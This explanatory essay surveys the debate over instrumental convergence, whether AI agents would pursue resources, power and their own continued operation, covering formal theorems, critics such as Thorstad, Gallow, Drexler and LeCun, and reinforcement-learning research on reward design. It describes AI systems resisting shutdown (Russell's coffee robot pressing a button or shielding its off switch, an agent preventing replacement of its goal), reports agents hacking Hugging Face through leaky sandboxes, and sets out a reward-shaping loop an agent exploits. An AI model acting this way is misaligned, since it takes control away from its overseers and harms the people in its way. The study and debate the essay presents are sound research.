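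The model also assumes that regions are independent, but in reality one region can affect another, as when a mine poisons the river downstream. If *h* were upstream of a region the agent valued, the agent might have reason to treat *h* more gently than the model implies, or to rebuild it completely.

Finally, the agent is outside its world. It isn't made of anything in the regions, so it can't destroy the hardware it runs on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its death only crudely, for example with a rule that its actions stop having any effect if some region enters a certain state. Other agents appear only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions.

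### How many agents would do this, and how much they would take

Several philosophers have questioned how much such results show about AI systems in general. They dispute how many agents would want to make full use of *h*, or how far agents would go in using it. Their criticisms do not undermine the claim that an agent could make full use of *h* without valuing it.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results about an indifferent agent plausible but not new. He gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds some every morning. But he denies that the theorems show that a wide range of agents would take enough resources to disempower humanity permanently. Theorem 3 shows that an agent will move resources out of a region when the gain elsewhere is large enough, but most decision-makers sometimes do that, and often they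 should. A catastrophe would require far larger transfers, and he finds no argument in the model that agents would usually favor them.

He also points out that the weight on *h* comes from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could easily make it large. The agent would then move resources into the region where people live. The bottom row of the table is a partial answer, since the agent there invests in *h* and still destroys the pattern its inhabitants wanted. But this answer works only if the agent and the people want different things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they would, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad correctly objects that the theorems don't support this claim.

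He also objects that the model's agent is clever enough to defeat humanity, yet its preferences are too simple to give it any reason not to. He suggests a simple change that might help. The agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ. In the first Bit Universe example, if γ were 0.1 for burning *h* and 1 for sparing it, burning would score 0.8 and sparing would score 6. This protects *h* only if the agent estimates γ well.

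Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues. They showed that, under most ways of reassigning rewards among states, an agent does better by keeping more options open. They inferred that agents will tend to resist being shut down, since shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. If intelligent agents would not enter Dreamland, because they would see that its states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the conclusion about shutdown was based on the same kind of counting.

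### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The draw doesn't favor any possible world over another, and learning how much Sia wants some worlds reveals nothing about how much she wants the rest. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. If her only choices are to strip *h* or leave it alone, she is equally likely to do either. When she has *n* choices in a single decision, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of making each one, which is at least 25% for three choices and 12.5% for four.

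This differs so much from Theorem 2 because Gallow lets Sia care about more than the agent in the model does. That agent scores only the final state of each region, whereas Sia may also care about what she does along the way. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, she may not want to stop to gather matter. Sia's desires are also drawn at random, and a draw of this kind has zero probability of making her exactly indifferent to *h*, which would require wanting every version of *h* equally. Theorem 2 therefore applies to almost none of Gallow's agents, although Theorem 3 could apply to those that care only a little about *h*.

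Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires in many situations, and to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take one prize now and end the game, or wait and choose one of four later prizes. If she cares only about which prize she gets, the first has a 1/5 chance of being her favorite, so she will probably wait. But a bias toward further choices isn't a bias toward resources, or even toward survival. If surviving a round of Russian roulette would give her another choice, while refusing to play would leave her with none, the same bias makes her more likely to play.

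Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what an agent will pursue. If Sia only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. Gallow objects to the prediction that superintelligent agents in general will probably seek resources. An agent whose plans require copper could still want it purely as a means.

### Extreme and moderate amounts

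Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, begins with the ordinary idea that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. It is natural to say that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but more likely than what? Comparing the act with doing nothing fails, because sometimes doing nothing is the best way to reach a goal. Sharadin concludes that promotion always involves a comparison with some particular alternative. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal *G* if

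P(*G* given φ) > P(*G* given ψ).

An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal with an extreme amount of resources than with none, but this is worrying only if those are its only options. If it can also get a moderate amount, the concern is whether an extreme amount would help more, and for many goals it wouldn't. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

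The Bit Universe has a similar case. Let the valued regions start as 0,1,1,1 and 1,1,1,1, and let *h* be worth nothing again. The agent burns one bit in *h* to flip the only 0, which gives it all 8 ones. It has no use for the other three bits in *h* and no reason to protect them, so they may survive or the agent may burn them. Theorem 2 still holds, since every optimal strategy burns at least one bit in *h*.

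Sharadin's argument is strongest for goals that an agent can achieve completely with few resources. It is weaker when more resources can keep raising the chance of success, even slightly. Bostrom's agent that cared only about one small volume of space could still use outside matter for computation and defense. Someone determined to maximize the chance of getting that stick of gum could spend the million dollars on guards for the store. Sharadin disputes how many resources agents have reason to take, but his account of reasons allows agents to take resources purely as a means.

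### When more resources are better for almost any goal

Tarsney gives the convergence thesis more support than the other critics do. He compares situations by the lotteries an agent could bring about in them, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful situation. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power can widen an agent's options like this because they help with whatever it is trying to do. The agent doesn't need to want energy for its own sake, since its utility function covers only outcomes.

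These results are compatible with Gallow's because the two use different descriptions of what the agent cares about. Tarsney's proof requires that the agent can reach the same outcome with or without the extra energy. If the agent also cares how it got there, as Gallow allows, getting there with the energy and getting there without it are different outcomes, so the set of outcomes reachable with the energy doesn't contain the set reachable without it. Tarsney says that applying his result to resources involves a good deal of idealization, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

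His proof that nobody can always rank an agent's options by power relies on choices like this one. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one scores 1 with the first option and 5/6 with the second. An agent that wants only one outcome scores 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second, so the two agents want different kinds of power.

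This difficulty largely disappears for an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. With nearly any goal, such an agent has reason to seek that power, unless it expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. Tarsney expects convergence to be much less useful for predicting behavior in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power, and where seeking more power is usually very risky and can rule out things such as a quiet private life.

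## The view that a machine with no evolved appetites will not pursue land or factories

Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney consider what agents that already have goals would do about resources. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador ask instead where an AI would get its drives. They argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.

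### Instincts without natural selection

LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence in this sense helps reach a goal but does not supply one. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built a survival instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. Our primate ancestors also used intelligence to gain social rank, so we associate the two. But LeCun and Zador write that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

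They point to other clever animals for support. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun later applied the same idea to companies in a post described in The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, saying that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

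The 2019 article is about survival and dominance and doesn't mention mines or land, but its argument extends to them easily, since an animal defending a territory also acts on an inherited urge. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich list resource accumulation alongside self-preservation and dominance among the drives typical of evolved creatures.

Much of this is common ground, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis similarly separates intelligence from goals. The argument from evolution gives a good reason to doubt that an AI would have an inborn liking for land. But people mine copper without any inborn liking for it, so concluding that an AI would leave copper alone also requires assuming that it has no goals copper would serve. The elephants don't support that assumption, because an elephant can't plan a wire factory, and its lack of interest in one is little evidence about an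 agent that can.

### Selection for useful work

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, published a more detailed version of the view in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, then revised it and renamed it *The Resource Frame* in January 2026. He argues that developers select AI systems for something different from what evolution selects for.

Natural selection acts on whole organisms according to whether they reproduce. Every living thing comes from an unbroken chain of DNA copying that goes back billions of years, so self-preservation had to come before everything else. In machine learning, developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce its errors on training tasks. They also keep the architectures that learn efficiently, the training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and the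 data that leads to the behavior they want. None of these steps favors a system for preserving itself or acquiring resources for its own use.

Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals. Breeders chose cattle for docility and milk, and dairy cattle now need people to look after them. Developers likewise keep the systems that people find useful and pleasant. He argues that "responsive agency" emerges by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Unlike an organism, an AI system doesn't have to reproduce, keep itself going or act on the world without being asked. Copies of a system can share what each has learned, so knowledge accumulates even if no single copy lasts. He also notes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

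Drexler had described such systems years before in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of that report gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate that knows hundreds of languages and easily handles multilingual puns, but is still just a translation app. According to another review, on the blog Bayesian Investor, ordinary software engineering produces components whose goals are limited to a specific output. Drexler saw no need to add goals that would make a system care about "large parts of spacetime".

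He is also more careful about instrumental convergence than LeCun and Zador are. In the revised essay he accepts the convergence arguments as correct given their conditions, and stresses the condition that a system must act on final goals, not just reason about them. The arguments would apply to a system that tried to get a second copper mine, but not to a planning model that wrote a report recommending one and then did nothing further.

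Drexler writes that a system could come to act like that through reinforcement learning in an environment, a design that keeps goals going over time, or the pursuit of profit. It could also do so through imitation, since language models learn from the writing of people who value staying alive and who pursue power and resources. This weakens the argument from evolution, because a model can pick up evolved habits from text. Drexler replies that such habits depend on context and are easier to change than a drive that organizes the whole system. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is less reassured. In a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, he writes that nobody gives a system the goal of survival, but staying in operation helps with almost any other goal, and imitation may reinforce the tendency.

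Drexler thinks the burden of proof falls mainly on his opponents. He says they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, whereas he only has to show that some capable designs don't. That is fair if the question is whether safe designs are possible. But the prediction that an AI will go after the world's copper would come true if just one sufficiently powerful system did so, and Drexler's own list includes commercial reasons why somebody might build such a system.

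### Machines that wait for a request

Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejected the idea that an AI would want anything. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes computers as devices that follow simple instructions. The results can be too complex to predict, but he doesn't take that complexity as evidence of desire. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

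Fortnow doesn't claim that an AI trained on text would ignore the physical world, and his argument doesn't imply it. A chess program also just follows instructions, and it still takes its opponent's queen. If training produced a system that kept ordering copper, the orders would go through whether or not the system had agency in Fortnow's sense. Commenters on his review asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, computation can produce at least the strong appearance of desires.

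The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), he distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, short-sighted targets that people program into machines. The drives persist in every context and belong to a creature with a sense of self. He writes that today's systems would sit there until the end of time if nobody gave them a request, and he quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects the same of a superintelligence.

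One of Boudry's readers replied that this was a good description of chatbots, but that people now use agents that pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this duration is growing quickly. Such an agent falls between Boudry's two meanings. It could spend a year on a single goal without any sense of self or fear of death. Its instructions would then matter more than the fact that it had waited for them.

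### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun had already argued about this in public in 2019, when he posted his article with Zador on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best strategy includes pressing the button, though nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

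Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person switches the robot off is 1%. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

If the robot presses the button, it is certain to get the coffee and scores 1. Making the chance smaller reduces the advantage of pressing it but never removes that advantage, because pressing the button doesn't lower the robot's score.

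Zador objected that in reality, pressing the button to disable someone would put the robot at risk, because people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing it carried a 5% chance of retaliation that stopped the robot, the robot would score only 0.95 and would do better to leave the button alone. Russell replied, correctly, that this was a different problem from the one he had described. His example proves that a robot can have a reason to disable someone without any instinct to do so, but it doesn't show how often real robots would have such a reason.

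LeCun responded by proposing a safeguard in the objective. If harming a person subtracts 10 from the robot's score, pressing the button scores 1 − 10 = −9, and the robot won't do it. But suppose the robot can put an impenetrable shield around its own off switch, an option that Zador raised himself. Using the shield harms nobody, so it still scores 1 against 0.99. Designers could add a penalty for the shield, and then for whatever the robot might try next. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to list, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before getting it right.

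LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off. He said that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and only incompetent ones would leave themselves no way to add terms to those objectives later. He added that even a very intelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. He also claimed that a second machine built solely to neutralize a dangerous one would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

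The last reply depends on the two machines having similar resources. An agent that had already gathered more computers than its opponent would not meet that condition, so the reply works best if someone acts early. Adding new terms to the objective has a similar weakness. A robot that has reason to stay switched on until it gets the coffee also has reason to stop people from replacing that goal.

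LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired ones, and offered the orangutans as evidence. If that were true of AI, an agent that wanted copper only as a means would pursue it only weakly. But in the earlier chain from ore to a result, the ore was worth less than the result only because of the discount for delay. Apart from that discount, an agent that plans well values a means it can't do without as much as the end. LeCun's claim may fit agents that plan badly better.

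The participants also disagreed about what people would build. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks when it saw the bad effects, which he considered an ordinary correction. Russell saw this as proof that capable people had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Alex Turner later complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody in the thread had realized they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the objectives an AI is likely to have.

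LeCun still thinks that good design is enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports his view that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky. Russell's robot is also doing exactly what it was asked to do when it disables the person in its way, so LeCun's account of the incident is compatible with Russell's argument. LeCun adds that such incidents are "totally preventable".

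In his latest remarks, made in Seoul on October 12, 2026, LeCun said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, with proper safety standards, developing it would be safer than building jet aircraft, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*. But in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says there is no question in his mind that machines will someday be as intelligent as humans in every domain. His confidence over the long run therefore has to come from the goals and safeguards that people build into them.

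### Wire for one town

Both sides can accept that an AI will use copper when a task calls for it, and both Drexler's and LeCun's systems would order it. They disagree about whether AI systems will have goals so open in scope and duration that more copper is always useful.

Suppose a town needs 500 tons of copper wire, and someone tells an AI to supply it by December 31. The AI scores 1 if at least 500 tons arrive on time and 0 otherwise, so extra or late wire adds nothing. A second AI is told to supply as much wire as possible for as long as possible, and it scores 1 for every ton it delivers. Each AI can buy wire from existing suppliers or put the same money into building plants.

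| Plan | Tons delivered by end of year 1 | Tons delivered by end of year 10 | Score on the town's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 500 tons a year | 500 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Spend a year building one plant, then make 800 tons a year | 0 | 7,200 | 0 |
| Spend five years building ten plants, then make 8,000 tons a year | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |

Neither AI likes copper. The town's AI buys the wire because, although it may understand how to build plants, they would open too late to help it. The unlimited AI builds the ten plants, and if it can keep expanding, it has reason to build more, open mines to feed them, and buy the land under both.

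The quantity and the deadline in the town's task restrain the AI in different ways. Without the quantity limit, the AI would have no use for a mine that opens in ten years, but it would have reason to buy every spool on the market and pull the wiring out of empty houses before December 31. If only the deadline were removed, the AI would need just 500 tons a year, but it might still try to own a mine to secure its supply, and it would have reason to stay switched on indefinitely. LeCun's reply that the robot stops caring once the coffee arrives doesn't apply to this version of the task, because the job never finishes. A real electricity company would probably want this version done.

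Even the fully limited task leaves the AI some reason to gather more than it needs. Suppose each supplier independently has a 90% chance of delivering the full order. One supplier gives a 0.9 chance of success, two give 0.99 and three give 0.999. An AI that cared only about that probability would keep adding suppliers, just as Sharadin's buyer of a stick of gum might keep hiring guards. If the AI's score also drops by 0.01 for each supplier, two suppliers score 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 and three score 0.999 − 0.03 = 0.969, so it stops at two. Until the wire arrives, it also has Russell's reason not to let anyone turn it off. The limits shorten how long that reason applies and reduce what the AI can gain by acting on it.

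Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have unlimited goals. In *Instrumental convergence*, a page on their book's website, they imagine it caring about anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange things, and suppose that some of its preferences "aren't fundamentally satiable". One such preference would be enough to keep an AI acquiring resources. If the town's AI also got a tiny reward, say 0.001, for each additional ton of metal under its control, it would finish the town's order and then go on collecting metal. Drexler would reply that nothing in ordinary development gives an AI such a preference by default.

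In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argues that long tasks make wanting hard to avoid, because a system that makes long-term plans and finds ways past obstacles instead of giving up is already steering the world toward particular outcomes. He allows that this comes in degrees. A commenter on the post agreed that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay consistent over time unless someone sets them up that way. The town's AI also fits Soares's description, since it has to find another supplier when one goes bankrupt, but its persistence in filling this year's order doesn't imply any interest in next year's.

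Drexler thinks people can handle even the largest projects by dividing them up. Some models would draft plans, people would choose among them, other models would carry out particular tasks with limited authority and resources, and still others would check the results. A mine that takes ten years to open is a hard case because someone has to keep track of the whole plan and revise it when prices or laws change. In Drexler's arrangement, people do that with advice from AI models, and the system that buys this year's equipment needs no goal that lasts beyond the purchase. A company could instead give the ten-year plan to a single AI and tell it to maintain the copper supply. That AI would have a use for land, factories and its own continued operation for at least ten years, without any evolved appetite for them.

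## The view that limited agents do better when they want useful things for their own sake

An agent that sees only a few steps ahead may never work out that it will need land and factories, so it might get further if it simply liked land. An AI with a ten-year plan can work out that need without liking land. Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed this idea into a theory and tested it on small simulated agents. They found that a limited agent can do much better when it wants something useful for its own sake. In one test, the advantage disappeared once the agent planned far enough ahead.

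### Choosing a reward by its results

Most work on reinforcement learning uses the same numbers to teach an agent and to judge it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, keep the two apart. They judge an agent by its fitness, a score for its whole life that stands for reproductive success in an animal. The agent itself learns only from its reward function, which may pay for quite different things. An optimal reward function is the one that leads a particular learner to the highest average fitness across a range of environments:

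*r*\* = the *r* that maximizes E[F(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of one life the agent leads with reward function *r* in a randomly chosen environment, F(*h*) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over many such lives.

By definition, the optimal reward function does at least as well as rewarding fitness itself, which is always one of the options. How much better it does depends on the learner and its environments, and can be found only by experiment.

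In the theory, evolution also sets the reward function to reflect what is useful in every environment, and each agent learns the rest during its life. Animals can be born liking water if water matters everywhere, but each one has to learn where its own river is. In the earlier table of ore, wire and computer, evolution (or a designer) would fill in the reward column, and the agent would learn the value column from experience.

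### Hunger and thirst

To test this, Singh and colleagues put a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four connected rooms. In each life, food stays in one corner and water in another, but these corners change between lives. After eating, the agent isn't hungry for one step. After drinking, it isn't thirsty, but it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. It can't eat while thirsty. Fitness goes up by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking doesn't directly add to fitness.

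Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and the best one was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalizes thirst only while the agent is hungry. The penalty is 0.04 per step, which is small compared with the reward for a meal, but twenty thirsty steps add up to 0.8 before discounting. Just after a meal, the function gives a higher reward for being thirsty than for not being thirsty. Singh and colleagues set this reversal aside because the agent is almost always hungry.

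They compared these results with the best reward function based on fitness alone, which gives one reward when the agent isn't hungry and another when it is. Every function that beat it penalized a hungry agent for also being thirsty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties did better than none. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they made this so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough.

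The winning agent cares about water directly, because its reward function has entries for both thirst and hunger. An agent without the thirst entry could still learn to drink, since thirst prevents eating and eating is rewarded. But it would have to discover by trial and error that drinking lets it eat after a long walk. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in a 2010 follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that a reward for fitness alone would be enough for an agent with unlimited time in an unchanging world and a learning method sure to find the best behavior, whereas their simulated agents generally have limited lifetimes.

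Somebody also has to find the right reward function. Trying each of the 3,240 candidates for a single life would take 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues averaged each candidate's results over several lives. The agent learns quickly partly because this search has already found some of what it would otherwise have to learn. A comparison that counted only the agent's own experience would understate how many steps it took to produce its liking for water.

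### Playing with boxes and searching for worms

A second experiment produced something like play. The food was in two boxes. When the agent opened a closed box, it had one step to eat before the food escapes, and the box later closed at random with food in it again. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain fitness during that time.

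The best reward function for this version gave a hungry agent more reward for opening a box than for other things it could do. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and by the time the food appeared it had already learned where to go and what to do. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point. The agent rewarded for opening boxes also ran back and forth between the two boxes, while the agent rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one until it closed.

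Soares argued that an agent could explore because it calculated that exploring was worthwhile. But the agent with the boxes had no basis for that calculation, because the boxes had always been empty in its experience. It liked boxes because the search for a good reward function took place in worlds where boxes would eventually contain food. If they had never contained food, the same liking would have led the agent to waste its whole life on them.

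The follow-up added a harder problem. Its agent lives in three dead-end corridors and eats worms, which appear one at a time at the far ends. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches that end, and it doesn't remember which ends it has checked since its last meal. It plans ahead perfectly given its picture of the world, but that picture leads it to expect worms wherever it has found them before.

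Singh and colleagues gave this agent a second source of reward, for actions that it hadn't taken recently in its current position. If *c* is the number of steps since it last took an action there, the bonus is proportional to

1 − 1/*c*

The agents could be rewarded for eating and for taking actions they had not taken recently. The second reward was 0 for an action last taken one step ago and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago. In lives of 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about 1 worm on average. An agent that moved at random ate about 60, and the agent with the best mix of the two rewards ate about 409.

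The agent that wanted only worms caught about 0.25% as many as the one that also liked variety. This gap is far larger than the 5% handicap Yudkowsky was willing to suppose for an agent with awkward goals. Christiano's worry that a handicap might turn out much bigger than expected is justified for agents like this one.

On the same problem, giving the agent a memory helped more than giving it a taste for variety. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, also tested an agent that had no such taste but could keep track of which corridors might still contain the worm. Over 200,000 steps, it ate about 115 worms per thousand steps, compared with about 75 for the forgetful agent with the best reward function.

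### What happens as planning improves

Sorg and colleagues examined the connection with planning directly by varying how many steps ahead an agent could look. They used the same three corridors, but now the agent could see the worm. The agent's designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they compared an agent rewarded only for eating with one that also received the bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently.

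If the worm is six steps away, an agent that looks three steps ahead and is rewarded only for eating chooses at random, because every plan it considers scores 0. The bonus gives the other agent a reason to try each corridor in turn, which eventually brings it close enough to see how to get the worm.

The bonus made no difference at a planning depth of 0, because both agents moved at random, or at depths of 8 or more, because eight steps were always enough to plan a route to the worm. It helped a great deal at depths in between. In some cases, an agent with the bonus did as well as or better than one without it that could look two steps further ahead.

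Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from having a reward that differs from its designer's goal. This would agree with what Yudkowsky and Soares say about superintelligence, but it also gives their critics a reason to think that less capable systems are different. However, the bonus in this experiment was for doing something new, and worms remained the only resource the agent wanted. The thirst experiment is closer to the question of copper, but its learner didn't plan, so the experiment can't show how the advantage changes with foresight.

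Another of their tests comes closer to making an agent value a means for its own sake. The designer's goal was for a simulated arm with two joints to swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible. Sorg and colleagues added reward for the height of the tip, which is useful to the arm much as ore is useful to an agent that wants wire. The arm's learning algorithm estimated values using grids of different resolutions, and the extra reward improved its results at all but the coarsest.

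They also gave an agent a dislike suited to its weakness, which was that it couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart. The shortest route to the worm led through that room. Rewarded only for eating, the agent kept going in and coming out on the same side, and it ate about 14 worms per thousand steps. With a penalty for places where its predictions had been poor, it walked around the room and ate about 90. The same penalty, with the same weights, also helped in a different world where a fan blew the agent backward. So a liking or dislike can be useful in more than one environment, provided the agent has the same weakness in each.

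### Food, possessions and land

Evolution has selected animals' rewards in a roughly similar way. Singh and colleagues review evidence that animals eat eagerly even when the food meets no bodily need, and that they prefer some tastes from early infancy. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

Psychologists can test whether an animal has learned to value something only as a means. An animal that has come to like a sound because food follows it soon loses interest in the sound when the food stops coming. But animals stay interested in exploring even when it isn't paired with food, so by this test they value exploring for its own sake. The case of the burned wire plant was the same kind of test.

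Singh and colleagues also quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion mathematically. A creature that fully understood the world would leave the most descendants if it wanted only descendants, but one that lacks full understanding does better if it also wants intermediate things such as food and sex.

The evidence about possessions is more mixed. In experiments, people who have just received a mug ask about twice as much to sell it as others will pay to buy one. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella et al., 2014) tested for this tendency among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and found it in those who had more contact with markets but not in those who lived in isolated areas. At least this form of attachment to possessions may therefore owe more to culture than to evolution.

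Dyson-Hudson and Smith (1978) argued in *Human Territoriality* that groups defend land where food is dense and predictable enough to make the effort worthwhile, and mostly don't elsewhere. This behavior alone doesn't show whether people see land purely as a means or have an inherited attachment to it that depends on conditions. Such an attachment would resemble the best reward function in the thirst experiment, which penalized thirst only when the agent was hungry.

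Land is a harder case than copper for Yudkowsky and Soares. Nobody smelted copper for nearly all of human evolution, so people could not have evolved a liking for ore because of what it makes. But land provided food, water and shelter wherever people's ancestors lived. According to optimal-reward theory, something so widely useful is a good candidate for an inborn liking. Part of a farmer's or a general's skill with land may come from an attachment that made their ancestors pay attention to it.

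Unlike silage or a plastics plant, land therefore can't show that people use things well without an evolved liking for them, but it doesn't show that the liking is necessary either. Finding out would require comparing people who are attached to land with people who aren't. A fund manager who buys farmland she never intends to visit is closer to the example Yudkowsky and Soares need.

An AI system might encounter computing power or money in nearly every training task, much as people's ancestors encountered land everywhere. In that case, the theory predicts that rewarding a limited learner for having these resources could help it, but not that training will make it like having them without such a reward.

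### Bonuses for useful steps

Developers often use reward shaping, which deliberately rewards an agent for steps toward a goal. An agent that gets no reward until the end of a long task may never reach the end by chance, and so may never learn that finishing is rewarded.

Take the earlier chain from ore to a result, with the same payment of 1 and the same discount of 0.9, but let the agent start with empty hands. To encourage the agent, its designer adds a bonus of 0.3 each time it picks up ore. The agent can now do the job, or it can pick up the ore and drop it forever:

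- picking up once and finishing the job: 0.3 + 0.9³ × 1 ≈ 1.03
- picking up and dropping endlessly: 0.3 + 0.9² × 0.3 + 0.9⁴ × 0.3 + … = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58

The second plan scores higher, so a good learner will eventually stop making computers. Before the designer added the bonus, finishing the job was worth 0.73 and the loop was worth nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′* it receives the extra reward

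F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount for one step of delay, here 0.9. Potential works somewhat like height on a hill. An agent gains by climbing, but has to give back what it gained when it comes down.

Let Φ be 0.3 while the agent holds ore and 0 in every other state. The extra rewards are then:

- picking up ore: 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27
- dropping it: 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3

The drop comes one step later, so one round of the loop is worth 0.27 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = 0, and repeating it adds nothing. Finishing the job also earns 0.27 for picking up ore and loses 0.27, after discounting, when the ore becomes wire. The total is still 0.73, so the agent finishes the job.

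The same cancellation happens with any potential. When the agent arrives in a state, it gains that state's potential, and when it takes its next step it loses the same amount, with the same discount. Over an endless run, everything cancels except a loss of Φ(*s*₀), the potential of the starting state. Every plan from that state has the same loss, so the best plan remains the best. According to Ng and colleagues, some well-known failures of reward shaping come from bonuses that don't have this form.

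A well-chosen potential can make up for a complete lack of foresight. If the designer sets Φ equal to each state's true value, as in the earlier table, with 0.729 for empty hands, every correct step earns exactly 0. This includes the last step, where the reward of 1 for the result cancels the loss of the computer's potential. Dropping the ore earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.15, and standing still with it earns about −0.08. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore always chooses correctly, although a designer who knew all those values would already have solved the problem.

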